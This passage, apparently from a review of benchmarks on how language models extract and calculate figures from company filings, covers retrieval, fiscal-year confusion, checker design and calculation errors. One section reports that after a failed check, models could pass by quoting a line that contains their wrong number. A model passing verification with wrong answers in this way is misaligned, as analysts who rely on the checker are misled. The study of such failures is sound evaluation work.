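The answer key gives 3,145, but Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model in the test, answered −2,874. It apparently chose the right length of time but the wrong year, so it reported a fall instead of a rise. The answer still passed the check because page 48 was among the pages supplied and the quotation was exact and contained 2,874. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require the model to quote the column heading and unit, then test whether they belong to the figure.

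### What retrying and reasoning changed

Retrying after a failed check raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. It never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and for four models that number rose significantly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the second attempt added 34 accurate answers and 22 wrong ones that passed. After a failed check, the model receives a message describing what the checker requires, and it can meet that requirement by finding a line that contains its wrong number. If wrong figures could cause harm, it may be safer to send a failed answer to a person than to retry.

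Reasoning worked better. With it turned on, all five models that offer it gave fewer wrong answers that passed, and the reduction was statistically significant for four. GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 82.3%, the highest score with reasoning, and its wrong answers that passed fell from 110 to 61. This fits the pattern of errors, since a model that reasons has more opportunity to check the heading and the unit.

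Qwen3.5-9B was the exception on accuracy, falling from 82.7% to 74.6%. Nandula had capped each response at 8,192 tokens. The model reached the cap on 180 questions and gave no usable answer on 88 of them. On the questions it finished, it did about as well as before (85.1% against 84.4%), so the fall was due more to the cap than to reasoning. With reasoning, the models generated 8 to 67 times as many tokens as in the plain setup.

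### Reading one figure from a whole report

Analysts often have the right report but don't know which page a figure is on. In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) collected 4,999 annual reports from 738 companies, averaging 138 pages each. They labelled each one with up to 31 standard figures, such as revenue, total assets and dividends paid, and tested four open models on 494 of the reports.

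In one task, the model received a whole report and a question about a single figure, and its answer had to be within 0.05% of the answer key. In the other task, the model had to extract all the figures in one pass. The scores below are the share of figures in the key that each model got right.

| Model | One figure at a time | All figures at once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 77.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 87.9% | 41.4% |
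| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 65.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 15.0% | 65.5% |

Three of the four models could usually find and read one figure in a document of about 100,000 tokens. In Nandula's test, where gpt-oss-20b had to search only three pages, it scored 97% on current-period statements. The longer document may explain some of the difference between the two tests' results, but the questions differ too. Moslonka and colleagues also used software to convert page images into text, and their annotators found that about a fifth of a sample of tables were not clearly aligned afterwards. A shifted column could make even a careful reader choose the wrong year.

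Nemotron scored 15% because it made a systematic scale error. Its score rose to 65.5% in the other task, where it had to fill in a fixed template, which suppressed the error. A very low extraction score can therefore come from one repeated mistake that a change of output format would largely fix.

Ministral, by contrast, filled in many wrong values, and only 44% of all the values it gave were correct. Even Qwen3.6-27B missed or misread about six of the roughly 27 figures in the answer key for a typical report. Extracting everything in one pass is cheaper, but these results are a reason to ask for one figure at a time.

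### Fiscal years

Period errors are harder to avoid when the year in the question is ambiguous. Daloopa, a company that sells financial data, encountered this problem in 2025 when it tested five chatbots on 500 questions that each asked for one published number (*An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*). The chatbots had to find the source on the web, so their scores reflect search as well as reading.

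ChatGPT, running GPT-5 Thinking, scored highest, at 64.2%. Marking was strict, and Grok lost a question by answering 1,459 when the answer key had 1,458.7. If answers within 1% count as correct, ChatGPT's score rises to 76.2%. Its strict score was 42.4% on the 170 questions about companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, which implies about 75% on the rest.

Confused years don't seem to explain all of that gap. ChatGPT got 98 of those 170 questions wrong, but Daloopa attributed at most 41 of ChatGPT's errors across all 500 questions to the wrong period, and that number includes refusals. Many of the companies with unusual fiscal years may also publish reports that are harder to find. Claude scored 91.6% when connected to Daloopa's database and 31.4% without it, but Daloopa sells that connection and also supplied the answer key.

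*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026), a newer test by two Daloopa employees, covered later models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored between 89% and 91% with the database and reasoning. With web search alone, Gemini and GPT-5.2 scored around 70%. Claude scored 20%, partly because its search tool returned only snippets of pages and partly because it often gave up.

Kim and Huang traced the 46 errors that Claude made in the best setup and found that it had confused the period in 29 of them. Daloopa's database names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is 2022. Claude queried the database for 2023, the label Islam and colleagues would also use, and received the figure for the following twelve months. Claude answered about 96% of the questions correctly for companies with a December year-end, where the two conventions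 agree, and 11 of 17 for non-US companies with a March year-end.

Kim and Huang attribute these errors to the database's undocumented labels, since Claude had understood the questions. A clearer description of the tool might prevent most of these errors. An analyst can avoid the same confusion by giving the date the year ends.

### What changes with larger models

The best extraction scores from 2026 are well above those of the small models. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tests what lenders call spreading, which means transferring figures from a borrower's accounts into a standard template. Across 1,312 fields from 84 documents, GPT-5.2 filled in 96.5% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 94.3%, compared with about 89% for human underwriters. Most of the documents are not SEC filings, and some fields require a calculation. Klees and Eber published the test through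 Taktile, which sells software to lenders.

Smaller commercial models did much worse here, though often for a reason unrelated to reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34.1%, but 59.5% of its outputs left the template incomplete. When it completed the template, 84.3% of its fields were right. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the model tended to leave the template incomplete on the hardest documents.

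In the best setup, most of the remaining errors came from putting a correct number in the wrong field, especially when dividing debt into short-term and long-term. Wrong values usually came from misreading which period a table covered. The low accuracy and large share of scale errors in Nandula's results therefore seem to occur mainly in small models, whereas period errors persist in large ones.

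*We tested 6 LLMs on SEC filing extraction*, by another data vendor, Financial Datasets, also found that models had little trouble reading tables. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 correctly extracted every figure from the earnings releases of industrial companies and retailers, and 93% of the figures from those of property trusts. The unusual errors occurred when a release gave two valid values for the same measure, such as the margins of two segments, and the request didn't say which one to use. No model can reliably answer such a request without asking for clarification.

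Newer models are not always better, however. Markelevich told Lugo that a later version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes than its predecessor in some areas, particularly with filings in web format. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Sporer, 2026) tested twenty models on broader comprehension, with 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 88.4%.

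Incomplete extraction also persists in recent commercial models. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used excerpts from 90 companies' 2025 annual reports, written in English, French or Greek. Each item combined excerpts in all three languages. In one task, the model saw marked figures and chose the accounting concept they had in common. In another, it received the concept and had to select every matching figure, including those for earlier years. An item had about eight matching figures among 41.

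Eight of the models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, named the concept correctly at least 97% of the time. But in 27% to 42% of the items where they named it correctly, they missed at least one matching figure. The figures they did select were mostly right. Gemini missed at least one figure in 28% of the items with three to six matching figures and in 46% of those with seven or more. Qian and colleagues turned off reasoning for the commercial models, which may have made omissions more common. In one of their examples, a model finds a French company's revenue for the current year but leaves out the previous year's, so an analyst can't calculate the growth rate.

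## How often does a model fail because it never saw the right page?

Nandula gave the model the right page for most questions, and Moslonka and colleagues supplied the right report. An analyst with a large collection of filings usually relies on software to find the right page first. In the 2023 test, GPT-4-Turbo answered 85% of the questions correctly when given the evidence pages, but 19% when it depended on a search of all the filings.

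### How software searches filings

The software starts by cutting each filing into passages. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for answering questions about 10-Ks, splits a filing into its standard items and then into passages of about 220 words. Kobeissi and Langlais use longer passages of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring passages share 128 tokens, so a sentence that falls at a cut usually appears whole in at least one of them.

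An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *FinVeriQA* uses 384 numbers per passage. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding model also turns the question into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's in direction.

Keyword search compares the words themselves. The usual formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and rare words count more than common ones. Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings.

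Some systems then use a reranker, a model that takes the question and one passage together and scores how well they fit. This is usually more accurate than comparing two vectors, but it is too slow for a whole collection. Kobeissi and Langlais rerank only the top 20 passages and pass only the best five to the language model.

Text extraction can also lose evidence before any search begins. Each item heading in a 10-K appears twice, in the table of contents and in the body. An early version of *FinVeriQA* used the one in the table of contents for NVIDIA's risk factors, so it extracted 40 characters of text instead of 114,916.

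### Why filings are hard to search

Questions and filings can use different words for the same item. One question in FinanceBench asks for Amcor's "year end FY2020 net AR", where AR means accounts receivable, the money that customers owe. Amcor's balance sheet lists this as "Trade receivables, net" in a column dated June 30, 2020, so the row label shares only the word "net" with the question.

A company's balance sheet also has the same row names every year, so its vectors differ little from one year to the next. *AfriEconQA* (2026) found this problem in World Bank reports. The search placed the right document among its top five results for 95.4% of questions, but it often confused paragraphs that differed only in year or scenario. For a question about Somalia's inflation in 2024, it returned a paragraph on historical averages, and the model answered 5.5% instead of 5.6%.

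A passage can also be separated from the heading that explains it. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) tested models on SpaceX's IPO filing. Passages from the filing's footnotes often made no sense alone, and a search of plain passages failed. Adding a short description of the context to each passage before computing its vector made the passages searchable. According to the paper, annual reports are rarely long enough to cause such a complete failure.

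Standard legal language causes a different error. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the main risks facing the car brand Zeekr. A reranker put general paragraphs about Chinese listing rules and data regulation above those about Zeekr's dependence on sales in China. All these paragraphs were about risk, so the reranker could not separate them by similarity of meaning.

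### Finding the filing, the page and the passage

Kobeissi and Langlais measured where the search goes wrong, using the 150 public FinanceBench questions and one shared store of filings. Document recall is 1 for a question if at least one of the top five passages comes from the right filing, and 0 if none does. Page recall is a fraction:

page recall = evidence pages found ÷ all evidence pages

The evidence for the question about 3M's capital expenditure as a share of revenue in 2018 is on pages 56 and 60 of the 2018 filing. If the search returns pages 58 and 60 of that filing, pages 56 and 58 of the 2019 filing and page 57 of the 2017 filing, document recall is 1 because the search found the right filing. Page recall is only ½ because the search found page 60 of the 2018 filing but not page 56.

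This measure is slightly too strict. Page 56 of the 2019 filing also shows 2018 revenue in its second column, so a model could still calculate the ratio.

Kobeissi and Langlais measured how much wording the best of the five passages shares with the evidence. The score in the table, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The last two rows are oracle settings, in which the software searches only the right filing or only the evidence pages.

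| Search method | Document recall | Page recall | Passage overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 32% | 7% | 0.12 |
| Short passages, each expanded to a larger one | 31% | 13% | 0.22 |
| Keyword search with learned weights (SPLADE) | 50% | 16% | 0.29 |
| BM25 and vector search merged | 61% | 23% | 0.27 |
| Abbreviations in the question expanded | 68% | 27% | 0.24 |
| Vector search | 88% | 34% | 0.35 |
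| Vector search with one invented passage | 86% | 40% | 0.37 |
| Vector search and reranker | 87% | 41% | 0.34 |
| Vector search with four invented passages | 85% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Four invented passages and reranker | 93% | 46% | 0.40 |
| Page scorer | 95% | 55% | 0.46 |
| Vector search, right filing only | 100% | 60% | 0.42 |
| Vector search, evidence pages only | 100% | 100% | 0.59 |

Plain vector search found the right filing for 88% of the questions but only 34% of the evidence pages. Even when the software searched only the right filing, it missed 40% of the evidence pages.

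Searching the other filings as well as the right one lowered page recall from 60% to 34%. For 12% of the questions, the search missed the right filing. For others, some of the five retrieved passages probably came from the wrong filings. A single passage from the right filing is enough for full document recall, so that score can be high even when the other four passages are useless.

Merging keyword search with vector search made the results worse. The merging formula gives each passage 1 ÷ (60 + rank) points from each search, so a passage ranked 30th by both gets 0.022 points, while one ranked first by vector search and 1,000th by keyword search gets only 0.017. Because keyword search performed so badly here, weighting the two equally could easily push good passages down. SPLADE was also at a disadvantage because it could process only the first 512 tokens of each passage.

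To get around the difference in wording, a language model invents a passage that might answer the question, and the software searches with that passage. Its figures are made up, but its language resembles a filing's. This raised page recall from 34% to 40%, and averaging four such passages raised it to 42%. Expanding abbreviations instead, such as "CAPEX" to "capital expenditure", gave a lower score than plain vector search.

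### What the page scorer gained

Kobeissi and Langlais then built a page scorer by training their embedding model on pairs of questions and evidence pages, so that a question's vector would be close to the vector of a page that answers it. The scorer ranks every page in the collection using the page's first 2,000 characters, and the software looks for passages only in the top 20. They trained the scorer on questions about 80% of the documents and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every document was used for testing.

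Page recall rose to 55%, compared with 46% for the best other method. On the 112 questions about 10-Ks, it rose from 45% to 62%. That is higher than the 56% for vector search in the right filing alone, so this oracle setting is not a true upper limit. It removes the other filings but still uses the untrained embedding model.

The scorer did worse than the best alternative on every type of filing except 10-Ks. On the 14 questions about earnings documents, its page recall was 10%, compared with 36% for the best alternative. The training examples came mostly from 10-Ks, so the scorer had probably learned their layout. Many of the questions also follow shared templates, which may have helped it. A firm whose analysts word their questions freely might see a smaller gain.

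Kobeissi and Langlais checked answers only on the 50 metrics-generated questions. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a matching number for 12% of them with the best other search method, 26% with the right filing and 30% with the page scorer. With the evidence pages, when the search was very unlikely to miss the right page, it still got only 34% (17 questions) right. GPT-5-mini scored 94% across all 150 questions when given the evidence pages, so a stronger model would probably benefit far more from better retrieval.

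The retrieval scores apply better to other models, because most of these scores don't depend on which model writes the answers. The exceptions are the scores for methods that use invented passages, because Qwen wrote those passages as well as the answers.

### Which questions suffer most

The page scorer found 81% of the evidence pages for metrics-generated questions. Each question type has 50 questions, so the scorer's overall 55% implies an average of about 42% for the domain-relevant and novel ones. The gap is smaller for vector search in the right filing, which found 68% for metrics-generated questions and an implied 56% for the rest. Financial statements have a predictable location and format, while the reason for a fall in margins could be in any of several paragraphs of management's discussion. Logical reasoning questions often need such explanations, so poor retrieval probably hurts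 them more than it hurts simple lookups.

A model needs every input to complete a calculation. To divide 3M's capital expenditure by its revenue, it needs both the cash flow statement and the income statement. If the search finds only the cash flow statement, page recall is 50%, but the model can't calculate the ratio. Average page recall can therefore overstate how often a model has all the pages it needs for a calculation.

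The chance of missing a page grows with the number of pages a question needs, much as the chance of misreading a figure grows with the number of figures. A search that found each page 60% of the time would find both pages for a ratio 36% of the time if its successes were independent. In practice they are not, because a search that misses the filing misses all its pages. A single search for a ratio also has to match two different tables with one vector, which may not be close to either. Searching for each figure separately avoids this problem, and the system in Nguyen and colleagues' test found the inputs for Verizon's quick ratio this way.

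Some common financial measures have to be calculated from several reports. In one task in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), the model has to calculate a company's operating expenses for the twelve months to June 2025. This requires three income statements, because the model has to add the first half of 2025 to the whole of 2024 and subtract the first half of 2024. The model receives statements for six periods in random order and has to pick the right ones. If it relied on retrieval instead, the search would first have to find all three.

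Comparisons between companies need even more evidence. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,500 questions built from 2,472 SEC filings. Questions that follow one company over several years need 3.0 passages on average, and those that compare companies need 5.6. For both kinds, the search persistently returned passages from the wrong year or company. Even a perfect search, if limited to five passages, could not supply all the evidence for the average company comparison.

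### When the right page arrives with similar ones

A model can also receive the right page but use another one. Seekr, a company that sells AI software, tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which, like company filings, look similar from year to year. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results for two open models.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
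|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

With the similar statements added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. A retrieval failure can't explain this drop, because the correct statement was still included. Seekr traced which source had influenced each answer and found that the models sometimes relied on a statement from another year.

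The much larger fall in the last row happened mostly because searches selected the wrong statement. Those scores exclude questions the models didn't answer, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Eighty questions is a small sample, and both models date from 2024, so newer ones may be less easily confused. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the finding. *Context attribution*, part of its product documentation, describes a feature that identifies which sources influenced an answer. Still, the result is consistent with the column errors in Nandula's test. It also means that giving a model more passages can confuse it, because each extra one may be a near-copy from another year.

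### Whole filings in the prompt

Many current models can take in an entire filing, so there is no need to search within it for the right page, but someone still has to choose the filing. The 84 filings in *AgenticRAG* total 9.8 million tokens, far too many for an ordinary prompt.

Chi and colleagues compared retrieval with putting whole filings in the prompt on FinanceBench, using a model to score the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. Including the whole 10-K scored 2.98, better than ordinary vector search at 2.21. Their retrieval system scored 3.32 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 3.59 with Qwen3-Max.

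That system divides the search among five roles, such as financial figures and legal matters. Before writing its searches, each role gets short summaries of relevant parts of the filings so it can use the filings' terms. With about 35 passages each, the full system found 76% of the relevant evidence and a single searcher found 58%.

Given the whole 10-K, the model got 64 of 143 answers fully correct, or 45%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79% with whole filings in 2023, so the marking was probably much stricter in this test. Chi and colleagues call the long-context model only a frontier model, and the retrieval systems used other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Several of the researchers also work for SimpleWay.AI, which supported the project.

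Other evidence suggests that long prompts still cause errors. Signal65's *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026) tested 91 models on business documents. With 32,000 tokens of text, 27 models scored above 95%, but with 200,000 tokens only three did. The average FinanceBench filing is about 117,000 tokens, between those two lengths. Accuracy also fell more than twice as fast on questions that combine several documents as on questions about a single document.

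Input length seems to matter less once a search has narrowed the material. *Hierarchical Reranking for Scalable Financial RAG System* (2026) tested splitting long inputs into segments and merging the results. This raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point for every model, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 81.5%.

### Searching more than once

Repeated searching has come closest to solving the problem for questions about one filing. The GPT-5-mini agent in *AgenticRAG* scored 92%, almost as high as the same model when given the evidence pages. An earlier agent with only keyword tools scored 33%, so the tools mattered as well as the number of search attempts. The newer agent could see each result's title and file name, which helped it tell similar passages apart.

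That score doesn't cover comparisons between companies because FinanceBench doesn't include them. In a separate test on web pages, *AgenticRAG* found that its agent did worst on questions with many relevant documents. It tended to explore a few of them in depth and miss the others.

An agent also has to recognise when to search again. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini on the FinanceBench questions, with a judge that could trigger up to two more attempts. The search returned 10 passages on the first attempt, 20 on the second and 30 on the third. Accuracy rose from 53% with one attempt to 86% with retries, but only when the judge had the reference answers. Without them, it accepted 31% of the answers. An analyst has no reference answers, so the 86% shows what retries could achieve with a nearly perfect judge.

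Agents may also stop searching too soon. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested them on US Treasury Bulletins, in which later issues revise earlier figures. The agents often accepted the first plausible number, even when told to find the most recent one. Attempts to make them check for revisions often led to repeated searches that filled the context and made them lose track of results they had already confirmed. With company filings, an agent looking up 3M's operating income for 2017 could likewise stop at the original report and never find the reclassified figure in the 2018 filing.

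## What goes wrong when the answer has to be calculated?

A model can have every page it needs and still calculate the wrong answer. Calculating a figure from a filing usually takes five steps:

1. Choose the formula.
2. Choose the line items that match the terms in the formula.
3. Read the figures for the right period and in the right unit.
4. Do the arithmetic.
5. Round the result and give it in the unit that the question asks for.

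Language models once had a reputation for failing at the fourth step. In recent tests, most of the failures come from the first three.

### A ratio from two statements

One public FinanceBench question asks for Adobe's operating cash flow ratio in fiscal 2015. The ratio compares the cash a company's business brings in with the bills it must pay within a year. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes the formula in the question (cash from operations ÷ total current liabilities) and lists the answer as 0.66.

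The first figure comes from the cash flow statement and the second from the balance sheet. In its results announcement, Adobe (2015) gives operating cash flow for the year as $1.47 billion and current liabilities as $2,213,556 thousand. In millions, the calculation is:

1,470 ÷ 2,213.6 = 0.664, or 0.66

The table shows what happens if a model picks a wrong figure from the same announcement. The arithmetic is correct in every row.

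| What the model used | Calculation ($ millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The right figures | 1,470 ÷ 2,213.6 | 0.66 |
| The average of two years' current liabilities | 1,470 ÷ 2,354.0 | 0.62 |
| Current liabilities from the 2014 column | 1,470 ÷ 2,494.4 | 0.59 |
| Total liabilities instead of current liabilities | 1,470 ÷ 4,724.9 | 0.31 |
| Cash flow for the last quarter only | 454.5 ÷ 2,213.6 | 0.21 |

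The last mistake is easy to make because the cash flow table in the announcement covers only the quarter. The annual figure appears in the text on the first page.

Rounding could also have changed the answer. A figure given as $1.47 billion could be anywhere from $1.465 billion to $1.475 billion, and the ratio rounds to 0.67 if the exact figure is above about $1.472 billion. For an answer to two decimal places, the model should use the unrounded figure in the 10-K.

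### A measure with more than one formula

Days payable outstanding estimates how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The basic formula is:

365 × accounts payable ÷ cost of goods sold

Accounts payable is what the company owes its suppliers on a particular day, while the cost of goods sold covers a whole year. The analyst therefore has to decide which day's balance to use, or whether to average two.

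Adobe calls these items "trade payables" and "cost of revenue". Trade payables were $93,307 thousand at the end of fiscal 2015 and $68,377 thousand a year earlier, so the average was $80,842 thousand. Cost of revenue for the year was $744,317 thousand.

| Method | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Average payables | 365 × 80,842 ÷ 744,317 | 39.6 |
| Year-end payables | 365 × 93,307 ÷ 744,317 | 45.8 |
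| Average payables, actual length of the fiscal year | 364 × 80,842 ÷ 744,317 | 39.5 |

The year-end method gives a 15% higher result because Adobe's payables grew during the year. *FinanceQA* (Mateega, Georgescu and Tang, 2025), a test of analysts' calculations, treats the average as the correct method because it better represents what the company owed over the year. But other definitions are in use. The data site Stock Analysis on Net defines the related payables turnover ratio simply as cost of goods sold divided by payables.

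FinanceBench uses a third version in a question about Amazon's fiscal 2017. It uses average payables but adds the year's change in inventory to the cost of goods sold, to estimate what Amazon bought rather than what it sold. The calculation requires five inputs from two statements: two years' payables, two years' inventories and one year's cost of goods sold. The expected answer is 93.86 days. The extra term would make no difference for Adobe, whose balance sheet has no inventory line.

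The Amazon question gives its formula, but other questions leave the choice to the model. One asks how many times the power company AES sold its inventory in fiscal 2022. The answer key divides the cost of sales by year-end inventory (10,069 ÷ 1,055 = 9.5). Dividing by the average of the two year-end balances, 1,055 and 604, would give 12.1. FinanceBench uses an average when it asks for AES's return on assets in the same year, so a model couldn't work out the expected convention from the other questions.

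The quick ratio has a similar problem because it has more than one standard definition. For 3M, the answer key subtracts inventories from current assets before dividing by current liabilities: (15,754 − 5,280) ÷ 10,936 = 0.96. The calculation in Nguyen and colleagues' Verizon example includes only cash and money owed by customers. The 3M version also includes items such as prepaid expenses, so it can make the same company look better able to pay its bills.

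### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each input right with probability *p* and the arithmetic right with probability *c*. If the errors are independent and the calculation has *n* inputs, the probability of a correct answer is:

*c* × *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.97, *c* = 0.98 and *n* = 5, as in the Amazon question, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98 × 0.97⁵ = 0.84. A model that seems reliable on single figures would get about one such question in six wrong. The table compares this model with one that has perfect arithmetic and one that reads figures more accurately.

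| Number of inputs | *p* = 0.97, *c* = 0.98 | Perfect arithmetic (*c* = 1) | Better reading (*p* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% | 93% |
| 10 | 72% | 74% | 89% |

Perfect arithmetic adds only about two percentage points regardless of the number of inputs, because the model does the arithmetic once. Better reading helps more as the number of inputs grows.

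The formula assumes that the model has already chosen the right definition. If it did so only 90% of the time, the 84% would fall to 76%.

Real errors are often not independent. For example, a model might take all five inputs from the wrong column in 3% of filings and otherwise read perfectly. It would then get all five inputs right, not just each one, 97% of the time, so its final answers would be right in 95% of cases instead of 84%. Errors can also cancel out, as when the numerator and denominator of a ratio have the same unit error.

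Some inputs are also harder to read correctly than others. The small models in Nandula's test, for example, misread segment figures far more often than current figures in the main statements. A calculation that uses one segment figure may therefore be more likely to go wrong than one that uses three figures from the income statement.

### Tests that supply the table

The best-known early tests of financial calculation gave the model the table or passage it needed. FinQA (2021) has more than 8,000 questions and answers written by financial experts. TAT-QA (2021) combines tables with text and has 16,552 questions from 182 financial reports. ConvFinQA (2022) has 14,115 questions in 3,892 conversations, where a question may depend on an earlier answer. These counts come from Islam and colleagues.

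Leading models now score close together on all three. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 31 models, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table shows the five that scored highest on FinQA and one small model for comparison.

| Model | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.8% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
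| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.8% | 87.6% | 94.2% |

Even the small Qwen3.5-9B matches GPT-5.4 on TAT-QA. Size also makes little difference among four Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, whose combined scores on the three tests range from 85.1% to 87.0%. The gap is wider on questions modelled on professional finance exams, where the smallest of the four scores 68.9% and the largest 83.8%.

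Even a small model can usually do the calculation when it has the right table and a clear question. An analyst can no longer learn much from the three tests about which of the leading models to use. It is unclear why such different models all level off near 80% on FinQA, but ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key may be part of the reason.

### Missing adjustments and assumptions

FinanceQA supplies the pages too, but its questions are closer to an analyst's work. Mateega and colleagues, of the company AfterQuery, recruited people with experience at hedge funds, private equity firms or investment banks to write them. For questions about a company, the model received the relevant parts of that company's 10-K, including the financial statements and notes, so failed searches can't explain the results. Answers received no partial credit.

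Basic questions can be answered from the filing. For assumption questions, the model has to estimate something the filing doesn't state. Conceptual questions come without a document. One example is to find the profit margin of a company worth twice its sales and five times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), which is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

| Model | Basic | Assumption | Conceptual | All |
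|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 42.1% | 2.2% | 85.6% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.1% | 4.3% | 64.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 2.2% | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6% | 2.2% | 51.6% | 31.1% |

The percentages imply about 38 basic, 46 assumption and 64 conceptual questions. On those counts, three of the models each got one assumption question right and Claude got two.

OpenAI's o1, the only one of the four built to reason at length before answering, was far ahead on conceptual questions. But on basic questions it did no better than Claude and got one fewer right than GPT-4o. Its stronger logic and arithmetic apparently didn't help with work that depends on accounting practice.

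Mateega and colleagues report that all four models failed a question about adjusted EBITDA for 2024. Companies and analysts adjust this measure to remove unusual items, and the models tended to apply a fixed formula and miss one or two adjustments. Another common error was using a simpler convention, such as year-end payables instead of the average.

In other cases, an analyst wants to recalculate a figure that the company already reports. Microsoft's 10-K for 2024 gives 7,469 million diluted shares, the number there would be if employees and investors converted certain rights into shares, but it doesn't show the calculation beside the figure. To check the figure, an analyst has to find each type of right in the notes, read its terms and work out how many shares it would add. A model that copies the printed figure hasn't done this calculation.

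The assumption questions required a step that the models almost never took. One asks for an estimate of Costco's variable lease assets in 2023. Costco reports operating lease assets and both kinds of lease cost, but not this figure. The expected method is to assume that assets and costs stand in the same proportion:

variable lease assets ≈ operating lease assets × (variable lease costs ÷ operating lease costs)

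The low scores on such questions are partly due to disputable reference answers. Accounting rules leave many variable lease payments out of lease assets, so a model that declined to estimate the figure might have had good reason. Mateega and colleagues also expect operating lease costs to be added back to EBITDA, which not every analyst would do. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged the models from stating assumptions. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but models also missed adjustments in a newer and much larger test.

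### BigFinanceBench: gathering data and calculating

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) built that test, *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, at Rogo, a company that sells AI software to financial firms. It has 928 questions written by 52 finance professionals, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors. A second expert recalculated each answer.

The models worked as agents that could search the web and SEC filings, open pages and run Python code, with up to 50 steps per question. Each of the ten models tried every question three times, and two model judges marked the results.

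The judges used a rubric for each question, with an average of 17 lines worth 1 to 10 points each. A question about Udemy, an online education company, shows how this works. It asks how much the yearly value of Udemy's business subscriptions would grow by the third quarter of 2026. The question tells the model to assume that existing customers keep spending at the rate Udemy reports for large customers, and that new customers add $25 million. The model has to find the starting value, $527.2 million, and the large-customer rate, 97%:

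527.2 × 0.97 = 511.38

511.38 + 25 = 536.38

536.38 ÷ 527.2 − 1 = 1.74%

Udemy also reports a rate of 93% for all business customers. A model that used 93% would get −2.26%, a fall instead of a rise. It would also lose at least 26 of the 32 points, because the rubric requires exact values at each stage. Only three of those points are for finding the rate, and the other 23 are for calculations the model would have done correctly using 93%.

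An overall score for calculation therefore includes many errors that began earlier. To separate these from errors in the calculation itself, Wang and colleagues sorted the rubric lines by their opening verb. Verbs like "identifies" marked a line as retrieval, "defines" or "assumes" as definition, and "calculates" or "adjusts" as calculation. They then looked only at runs with full marks for retrieval and definition, which they call a clean setup.

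| Model | Rubric score | Final answer correct | Runs with a clean setup | Calculation points earned in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 440 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 368 | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% | 444 | 86.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 35.7% | 395 | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 30.0% | 281 | 86.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 26.6% | 332 | 84.8% |
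| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% | 282 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% | 181 | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 20.8% | 186 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3% | 6.6% | – | – |

The nine models with a figure in the last column differ by 24 points in their rubric scores, but by only 3.5 points in calculation after a clean setup, so most of the difference between the strong and weak models among them arises before the calculation begins. Wang and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 Mini because it had few clean runs and did unusually badly in them.

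The figures of 12% to 16% in the last column, which the paper labels "raw calc", are shares of rubric points, not the share of sums that models get wrong. Calculation lines also give points for choosing the right operation or making an adjustment, so a model that forgets an adjustment loses points even if its arithmetic is perfect. Errors in the answer key may account for other lost points.

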